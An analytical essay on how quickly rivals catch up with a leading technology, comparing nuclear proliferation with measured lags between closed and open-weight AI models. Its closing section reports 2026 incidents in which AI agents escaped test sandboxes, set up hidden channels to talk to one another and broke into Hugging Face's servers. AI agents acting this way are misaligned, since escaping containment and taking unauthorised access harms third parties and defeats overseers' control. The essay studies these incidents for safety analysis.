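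A country can also get some of the benefit of nuclear weapons without building any. Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence, and quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who thought a really smart country would develop the capability and stop there. *The logic of latent nuclear deterrence* recounts how a Yugoslav general warned that his country would arm itself if attacked, and names Argentina, Spain and Taiwan among the countries that have used the same approach. Fuhrmann also measured how rival countries' voting at the United Nations changed once one of them could make bomb material. Their positions moved 8% to 12% closer together if that country showed restraint, and 10% to 32% further apart if it was racing for a weapon. Racing also carries military risks, since Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

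Some countries remain able to build nuclear weapons for decades without doing so. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which could all build a bomb quickly, and says that few if any foreign observers believe they are running a programme to do it. The Netherlands has had centrifuges since the 1970s, and inferring from them that it had a bomb would have been wrong throughout that time.

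Capacity that looks civilian can still be intended for military use. Of the 31 capable countries, 22 had built at least one of their plants partly for military purposes. Only ten countries got a bomb, so about a dozen had started toward one and stopped, which suggests that even a known attempt often doesn't produce a weapon.

### Ordinary technologies

Most technologies are not restricted by treaty and have many buyers. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships and under ten years for the internet. For every decade later a technology was invented, the average lag was about four years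 shorter, and this trend began long before computers.

The forty-five-year figure is an average over all countries, most of which were not trying to be first. Bostrom's gap is the time until the quickest follower, which is bound to be much shorter. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added that poor countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich ones but use them much less intensively, so a technology that has spread to a country may have only a few thousand users in the capital.

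A more serious problem with applying these figures is that Comin and Hobijn measured use, and a country can use a technology it does not know how to make. Most countries with mobile phones have never manufactured a phone chip. The argument from diffusion depends on there being a second builder, not just a second user.

*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes a reply to Bostrom from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a coalition, and rarely give a small group lasting dominance. A group gains more by selling or leasing a valuable technology than by keeping it, he reasoned, because the technology is worth more the more widely it is deployed. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity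 to outcompete the rest of the world.

That is a good reason to doubt that one company will hoard a powerful AI system for long, but it doesn't show that anyone else can build one. A company that rents out access to its model spreads the benefits on the first day, yet it may remain the only one able to build such a model for as long as its lead lasts. Renting out access also lets rivals study the model, which is a large part of how they catch up in AI.

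### Leads in ideas and leads in months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) tried to work out how the length of a technological lead should change with the pace of progress. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow world domination, and a soft takeoff is gradual AI progress spread over years and many projects. Kokotajlo agreed with Christiano that AI would probably resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still come to dominate.

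Kokotajlo argued from military history that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered them. Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. No country got that far ahead, because technology leaks out of whole economies. England passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the plans out. If AI progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a single company could guard its secrets better than a country could. He noted that the Soviet Union was still four years behind despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability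 to dominate at 30% or more.

Commenters attacked the claim that a project could keep such a lead, but Kokotajlo says none of them caught his mistake, which was to confuse a lead measured in ideas that nobody else has with a lead measured in time. He found it himself while trying to improve the argument, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Suppose a leading project has 120 private ideas and its rivals gain ten ideas a month, so they need twelve months to catch up. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain a hundred ideas a month and can catch up in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,200 private ideas.

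How far a leading project can pull ahead depends on where its progress comes from. If every project keeps everything secret and all of them accelerate in the same way, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from published work that everyone can use, its advantage in ideas grows only slightly and its lead in time shrinks sharply. In that case, Kokotajlo wrote, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the corrected argument nearly reversed his original conclusion, at least to the extent that many projects share in the progress. He still thought a company doing about 30% of all the relevant research at the start would probably be able to pull away, and he expected leaks and spying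 to speed up less than research.

His correction partly supports the argument from diffusion, because the gap between a leader and its followers isn't a fixed number of months. If methods circulate freely and progress is accelerating, a rival should match today's best system sooner than the 49 months it took with the atomic bomb or Bostrom's median of 20 months. But there is no reason for the gap to shrink if the leader does much of the research itself and publishes little of it. Bostrom also raised the possibility that a follower could fall so far behind that it could no longer use the leader's advances, because they depended on methods its own equipment couldn't support.

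### Which of these conditions AI shares

Cost kept the number of nuclear powers small at first. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, and few governments could have paid for anything similar. A frontier model is also expensive, but private companies can pay for one. The chips are on general sale in most countries, and a data centre earns money from other work, so an AI project doesn't depend on a government deciding to build a weapon. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, much faster than plutonium ever did, so a system that only three companies can afford to train this year may be affordable for thirty in a few years.

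Secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb but did not prevent it. Of the 31 capable countries, 21 built at least one plant covertly, so hidden capacity has been common, though most of these plants eventually came to light. AI developers have a harder time keeping secrets than wartime Los Alamos did, because their engineers change employers freely, they buy from the same few suppliers, and they make money by letting the public use their products.

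Demonstrating a technology speeds its spread, while secrecy slows it. Before 1945, a government considering an atomic bomb risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb was possible. Releasing an AI model likewise shows other developers what is possible, and it also lets them question the model and train their own on its answers. Nuclear tests gave foreign laboratories less help, since the radioactive dust they collected revealed something about the designs but could not be used to build a bomb.

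The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, around when the rate of building fell from 4.4% to 0.8%. By the end of 2012, about half of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants were under international inspection. The treaty doesn't explain all of that fall, since the countries with the strongest motives had mostly armed already and many of the rest had American protection. Countries also remain interested in the underlying technology. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) reports that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and that countries are considering plants of their own in case supplies fail. AI has no equivalent treaty. The closest thing is export controls on advanced chips, which apply only to some countries.

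The comparison with the bomb is weakest on demand. A government can gain influence just from being able to build a bomb, but a company has to train a model before it can earn anything from it. No developer of frontier models has an ally that will protect it from its competitors in return for not competing. For groups that already have the chips and the people, 1.6% a year is therefore much too low a starting point for AI. The six gaps between the superpowers, which ranged from one month to five years, are a better guide to how soon the nearest competitor catches up, because both rivals badly wanted the same thing. The nuclear record is more relevant again for the fourth or fifth competitor, because money and materials hold those groups back.

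Unlike any of the technologies in the historical cases, a trained model is a file. After Fuchs handed over the design of the bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one. Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model has the complete model and needs only enough computers to run it, which takes far fewer chips than training did. The thief would have a comparable system without being able to make the next one.

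## How soon other developers have matched leading AI systems

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. The paper showed other developers that such a model could be built, as Hiroshima had shown governments that an atomic bomb could. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier traced which developers matched GPT-3 and how. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if its developers had trained it to predict text, using at least 10^23 computing operations and a network that uses all its parts to process every word.

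By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had a better model called Gopher. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and took until May 2022, 23 months by Cottier's count. Its copy, OPT-175B, was the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could get. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to copy GPT-3 and failed.

Most followers made small changes to published methods and trained their own models rather than copying GPT-3 exactly. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that developers had built this way before Meta's. He thought independent discovery of the kind Merton collected had played little part. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to develop a similar model, with a range of one to eighteen months.

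DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI built it. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that making language models bigger would be so useful. At least three laboratories could therefore have built GPT-3 when only OpenAI had, and Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor that sped up the others. Developers catch up quickly partly because they have an example to follow, so their speed is weak evidence about a system that nobody has shown publicly.

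For other developers, the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was computing power, followed by skilled engineers. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that OPT-175B's, two years later, cost $1.7 million, about a seventh as much, largely because of newer chips. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. He estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 on a total budget of $2 million. With $10 million, a group could have done it with about four people who had two years' experience of training such models between them. Running an existing model was far easier. By late 2022, hundreds or thousands of people could run a GPT-3-like model on their own, and about $240 of rented computing would produce 150 million words in a day.

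### Silence on both sides

Gopher is also a rare documented case of a laboratory secretly matching a leading system. DeepMind published its paper on the model in December 2021, a year after training it. Anyone who suspected during that year that another laboratory had matched GPT-3 would have been correct. By Cottier's estimate, OpenAI also delayed publication, and could have released the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did.

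These delays change the lag, depending on what one wants to know. The lag between two systems coming into existence is

lag between announcements + leader's silence − follower's silence.

GPT-3 and Gopher were announced 19 months apart but completed about 11 months apart, because OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months after completing it and DeepMind waited twelve months to announce Gopher. The 11-month gap is the relevant one for judging whether a second system exists today.

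Release dates can also understate how far behind a follower is. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about technology and China, said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023. If another developer had finished training a comparable model four months after that and released it immediately, it would have been about 11 months behind OpenAI. Later in 2023, the same speaker thought that no model with open weights came close to GPT-4.

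### Lags since 2025

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the comparison roughly measures how far the leading American companies are ahead of their closest outside competitors.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months and 8 points.

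The lag in months doesn't match the gap in points. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months to close. One reason for the mismatch is that scores rise in steps, as each new model comes out. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in the data that Epoch AI published in May. That is below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, and slightly above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model released more than eight months earlier. The uncertainty range for K2.6's score spans about 11 points, which is nine months of progress, although some of that error probably affects all the models alike.

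In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier.

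The institute also ran models ten times each through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It gave the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an Epoch index of cyber benchmarks. The two sets of tests differ too much to show whether the gap widened between July and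 October.

Gaps tend to be larger on tests that developers cannot see in advance. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but eight months behind on a set that CAISI had fixed beforehand, which included some non-public benchmarks.

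CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each question j a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and then asked when American models had first reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out 460 points below GPT-5.5, the best model tested, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds on a typical task were thus about 14 times better.

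The overall figure does not show how much the results vary between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems on one public test of advanced school mathematics, against 92% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. A developer can train on questions like the public ones, on purpose or by accident, and can omit poor results from its report.

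CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two very recent Claude models. CAISI matched its overall ability to a model six months older and found it well behind Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's work on the subject, includes another measurement, of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The table compares the results.

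| Published | Tester and test | Follower | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight models, average | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI, five fields, some private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson, general index | Best open-weight models, average | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
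| July 2026 | AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, furniture photographs | Best open-weight models | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

All of these lags are between three and eight months, well below the median lag of 20 months between the superpowers in Bostrom's list. The best open-weight model has probably been about half a year behind the best closed one, and somewhat further behind on tasks its developers could not prepare for.

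### One model, two verdicts

The same model can look nearly level with the leaders on one test and far behind them on another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, behind only the two newest American models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports this ranking and the verdict of Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

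A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

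Both results can be right because one covers a broad mix of tasks and the other covers one dangerous skill. The ranking shows only that K3 is comparable to the leaders in the loose sense.

But a model that trails the leading systems can still be dangerous. K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, by using fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

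People's impressions of the gap also depend on things the tests don't measure. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. Some of them suspect a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. This is a form of the claim about a hidden system, which the lags between public models can't confirm or rule out.

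### What the lags leave out

All the lags in the table start when a company releases a model. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a lag counted from the release misses the four months after the announcement. Leading companies are also usually testing something stronger than anything they sell. The best system in existence is therefore probably more than half a year ahead of its nearest follower outside the leading companies, unless that follower also has an unreleased system that is stronger than its released ones.

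The lags also describe only the fastest followers. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released Medium 3, which scored about the same in Epoch AI's October data as a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was only three months, because it is based on whichever open-weight model is best at the time.

The next few developers after the fastest follower can be close together, though. In April 2026 Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released models that scored within two points of each other on Epoch's index, a gap of less than two months of progress. The third country to build a strategic technology usually took many years longer than the second, but AI has looked different so far, at least among companies with similar chips and access to the same published research.

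The table also omits gaps that are still open, because nobody can measure a lag until the follower has caught up. The gaps that have closed are the easier ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI said its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether or when open-weight models would make the same jump. If a follower matches ordinary improvements in five months but takes fifteen to match a breakthrough, the published lags will still average five months for more than a year after the breakthrough.

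### How followers keep up with less computing power

Developers that trail the leaders do well given how little they spend. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. He considers whether they could make up for this by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

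He doubts that the poorer companies invent faster, because testing a new method takes a great deal of computing, the richer companies can pay more for researchers, and most of the big advances came from Google and OpenAI. The opposing argument is that scarcity makes companies frugal and more willing to try risky ideas, and he credits DeepSeek with several innovations that save computing.

Copying works well once someone has shown that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. But the leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models' weights. And even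 a follower that understands a new method on the day it appears needs perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders keep advancing.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, helps the follower much more than the leader. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. One published distillation of DeepSeek's R1 model needed only about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Ho acknowledges that his evidence on how much computing distillation saves is patchy. He tentatively guesses that it makes a tenfold gap in computing several times smaller but doesn't close it.

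He also gives reasons why distillation alone isn't enough to catch up. Smaller copies lose more ability. When developers distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into a model with 32 billion, the copy scored 72.6% on a test of competition mathematics, against R1's 79.8%. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. And learning to reason in a wide range of situations seems to take a lot of trial and error, which the follower has to do itself.

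Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article, gives distillation less credit. It says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work, and notes that Z.ai has been building this line of models since 2021. Both explanations can be true, since training well on another model's answers also takes skill.

Kimi K3's uneven results would make sense if distillation mattered a lot. The Decoder, a German technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain the model's weakness in cyber attacks. The public versions of American models have safeguards meant to stop them from helping with such attacks, so a company training on their answers would find few good examples of that skill. Nobody outside Moonshot has shown that this happened.

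Because followers depend on the leaders' models, the lags are also less informative about hidden systems. If followers are fast partly because they can query those models, a leader that keeps its best model private also slows its followers. The half-year lag then applies to released models, and the lag behind a model that outsiders can't query is probably longer.

The leaders have begun to guard their models more closely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and that companies now obscure the reasoning their models write out before answering. It also reports that Washington has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result. It suggests that a gap of three to six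 months could grow to nine. Artificial Analysis also changed its method while the scores were moving apart, so part of the recent widening may be due to that change.

### Near-ties among the leaders

The leading companies match one another much faster than outsiders match them. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They score 155.9 and 155.3 in Epoch AI's data, which is a tie given the uncertainty. Two weeks later, Google released a model that scores 156.6. By late May, the best models listed for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of one another, a gap equal to less than four months of progress.

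Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, though Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. CAISI later tested both on nine benchmarks. Mythos Preview did better on five and GPT-5.5 on four, but several of the differences were smaller than the margin of error. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a benchmark of browser attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 led on a set of hacking puzzles, 71% to 66%. Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, judged Mythos Preview a major advance in turning flaws into attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. So within weeks a rival had a system that was comparable overall but well behind at turning flaws into attacks, the ability that had worried people most.

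Release dates probably make the leaders look closer than they are. A company can hold a finished model until a rival releases one, so two models can appear within days of each other although one was ready months earlier. Leads have also lasted longer in the past. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Even so, in 2026 another developer usually matches the best public system within weeks or a few months. That developer is normally a well-known company with a large stock of chips, so these matches are much weaker evidence about what an unknown group has built.

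### Cheaper training: the access and performance effects

The number of developers who could build a given system grows as training gets cheaper. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Their model has two parts. Money i buys an amount of computing f_h(i), which depends on the price of chips, and computing b produces a performance f_a(b), which depends on the quality of the methods. The performance that a sum of money buys is therefore

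f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve every year. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year, so the groups with the biggest budgets move ahead as well (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues trace how one ability spreads over time. At first nobody can afford to train a model that has it. Then a company with a very large budget can, followed by a company with a moderate budget and finally an individual. By then, the large company has a much better model. Dangerous abilities should spread in the same order, appearing first at the biggest spenders and later reaching groups that are harder to watch or coordinate.

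The leaders' advantage disappears if performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra spending improved them very little and everyone else caught up. Nobody has found such a ceiling for general-purpose AI, and the leaders have also raised their budgets. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

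With a few simplifying assumptions, the model also predicts a lag. Suppose the leader spends K times as much as the follower, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year for both. The follower will be able to match the leader's current model after

log K / log g years.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about sixfold a year. With g = 6 and a tenfold gap in spending, the formula gives a lag of 15 months, much longer than the four to eight months that testers mostly find. By the same formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a 1.8-fold spending gap and an eight-month lag to a 3.3-fold gap.

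Followers therefore perform as if they had a third to a half as much computing as the leaders, although they have about a tenth as much, so their money goes three to five times further. This fits well with Ho's guess that distillation is worth a several-fold increase in computing. Copied methods would help too, and the gap in spending on a single training run may be smaller than the gap in total budgets.

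One pair of models suggests that this last explanation isn't enough. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and that Kimi K2.5, which came out nearly six months later, took 5.8 × 10^24, about one-eleventh as many. K2.5 scored less than two points lower. At a sixfold yearly rate, six months of progress would account for a factor of about 2.4, leaving a factor of nearly five unexplained. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the remaining factor could easily be off by half.

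### A worked example

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and five groups in the world can pay for it. If methods improve sixfold a year and everyone has access to them, the same result costs $167 million after one year and $28 million after two.

The number of groups that can pay a given price depends on how budgets are distributed. The simplest assumption is that this number varies inversely with the price, so six times as many groups can pay when the price falls to a sixth. If the cost falls sixfold each year, five funders become 30 after one year and 180 after two. The table shows how much these figures depend on the assumption.

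| How the number of funders responds to a sixfold fall in cost | Today ($1 billion) | After one year ($167 million) | After two years ($28 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises about 2.4-fold | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| It rises sixfold | 5 | 30 | 180 |
| It rises about 15-fold | 5 | 73 | 1,080 |

The 180 groups could build a system like the best one of two years earlier, but not the best one of their own day. The five richest groups would still have $1 billion, which would by then buy 36 times as much effective training as before. Someone worried about a rival to the current leader should therefore count about five groups in any year. But if the worry is a fixed danger, such as a model that can break into hospital computers, the count should include everyone who can now afford to build a model like the first one with that ability.

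Being able to pay for a system also doesn't mean a company will build one. Thousands of companies could have found $12 million in 2020, but Cottier was 85% confident that publicly known GPT-3-like models came only from companies that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million, or from partnerships with them.

The final run is also only part of a project's computing cost. GPT-3's total computing cost was about four times that of its final run. At that ratio, a project with a $28 million final run would cost more than $100 million, and far fewer than 180 groups could pay for that. But chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which would halve the $28 million in that time.

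The example assumes that any buyer can get computing at the going price, and limited access to chips is the most obvious reason this could be wrong. A training run needs thousands of advanced chips working together. Few companies design or make such chips, a few large buyers take much of the supply, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. A group with $167 million but no access to a suitable cluster isn't an able funder. Ho expects the controls to keep the gap between American and Chinese companies from narrowing much for two or three years, but says that smuggled or rented chips and China's own production make the longer term harder to predict.

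Secrecy is just as important, because only developers who know the methods get the sixfold gain. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such advances now reach other companies mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery. If followers get only a threefold gain each year, the run still costs $111 million after two years, and the inverse rule gives 45 funders instead of 180.

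Open weights make capable systems easier to obtain, because a group that can download a model needs only the computers to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. This does not settle whether a downloaded copy counts as loose.

The starting price in the example is also uncertain. As Pilz and colleagues point out, the leading developers are reluctant to disclose even how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, as Epoch did for GPT-5.

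If outsiders overestimate the cost of training a leading model, they also underestimate how many groups can already afford one. By the inverse rule, if the true cost were $250 million instead of $1 billion, 20 funders could afford one today instead of five. A large cluster would then also be a less reliable sign of who could have a leading model, because a company with good methods and modest hardware might have one.

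Modest hardware also limits research, though, because researchers need computing power to find better methods. By Ho's figures, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy from others, spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A group working in isolation would have to pay for all of those experiments itself. Ho also says the richest companies can now run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, and he expects this to matter much more within a few years. If he is right, a company could pull further ahead even if its rivals' share of the world's chips stayed the same.

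## From a system that exists to one that is loose

A company that matches a leading model normally runs it much as the leader does, on chips it owns or rents, with staff who can shut it down. A second system can therefore exist without being loose. Most of the evidence on whether systems get loose dates from 2026, when AI agents repeatedly got into other people's computers without permission.

Newspapers called many of these cases escapes. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates four things the word covers. He says that breaking in (unauthorised access to someone else's computers) and breaking out (getting past the barriers around a test or training environment) have both happened. He considers the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, hypothetical but perhaps near.

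When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the model's weights usually stay on the developer's chips. Those chips compute each action, and only the resulting commands travel to the victim's machine. If the developer stops the chips, the commands stop. Software the agent has already planted may keep running, but security teams have dealt with planted software for decades. Sourbut puts the damage from ordinary cybercrime in the trillions of dollars a year and still calls it largely manageable.

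An AI system can break into other organisations' computers without first escaping its test environment, and it can escape without attacking anyone. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* describes how Anthropic's models broke into companies using internet access that a testing partner had given them by mistake. The same article covers a report on 7 August by the security company Frontier Security that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) that the UK AI Security Institute gives away to researchers. K3 didn't go on to attack anyone. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, published a few days before the K3 report, counted that attack as the only break-out among the incidents then known.

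Full escape would make a system loose. Sourbut wrote about two months before early December, on 9 October, and no incident made public by then or since fits that type. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, dated 30 November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines into the Hugging Face attack, the misconfigured Anthropic tests, a weakness in how a coding tool trusted the computer it ran on, and a controlled study by Anthropic. He classed the first three as infrastructure failures, and no system in any of the four ended up running beyond everyone's reach.

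The case for calling infiltration hypothetical is weaker. Infiltration presumably means an AI system working against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. In June, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to one of the company's own software stores. Whether that counts depends on how much access and purpose the definition requires. Sourbut uses the Hugging Face attack as his running example but still classes infiltration as hypothetical.

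### The record for 2026

The largest case began months before anyone outside OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI's August technical report dates the first unexpected communication between its agents to May, when they began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. An outage followed in early July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the messages around then and removed the agents' means of posting them, but that the agents soon had another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several other signs that its models were leaving their test environments.

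Then, on 7 and 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board that one agent started on the evening of 8 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By their account, the agents had working login details on 10 July and were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, though Fortune dates the hack to 9 July. By the next morning many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified,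 and the attack subsided.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack first. On 16 July it announced that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI, which didn't yet know that the agents were its own, got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. On 19 July OpenAI identified the attack on its software store. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

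OpenAI could have ended these runs at any time, since they were its own tests, but it didn't connect the attack with its own agents until more than a week after most of the activity was over. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company used only internally, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use that model either. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, puts the summer's incidents at level 2 of a loss-of-control scale that runs to 5 and credits Hugging Face with detecting and containing the agents.

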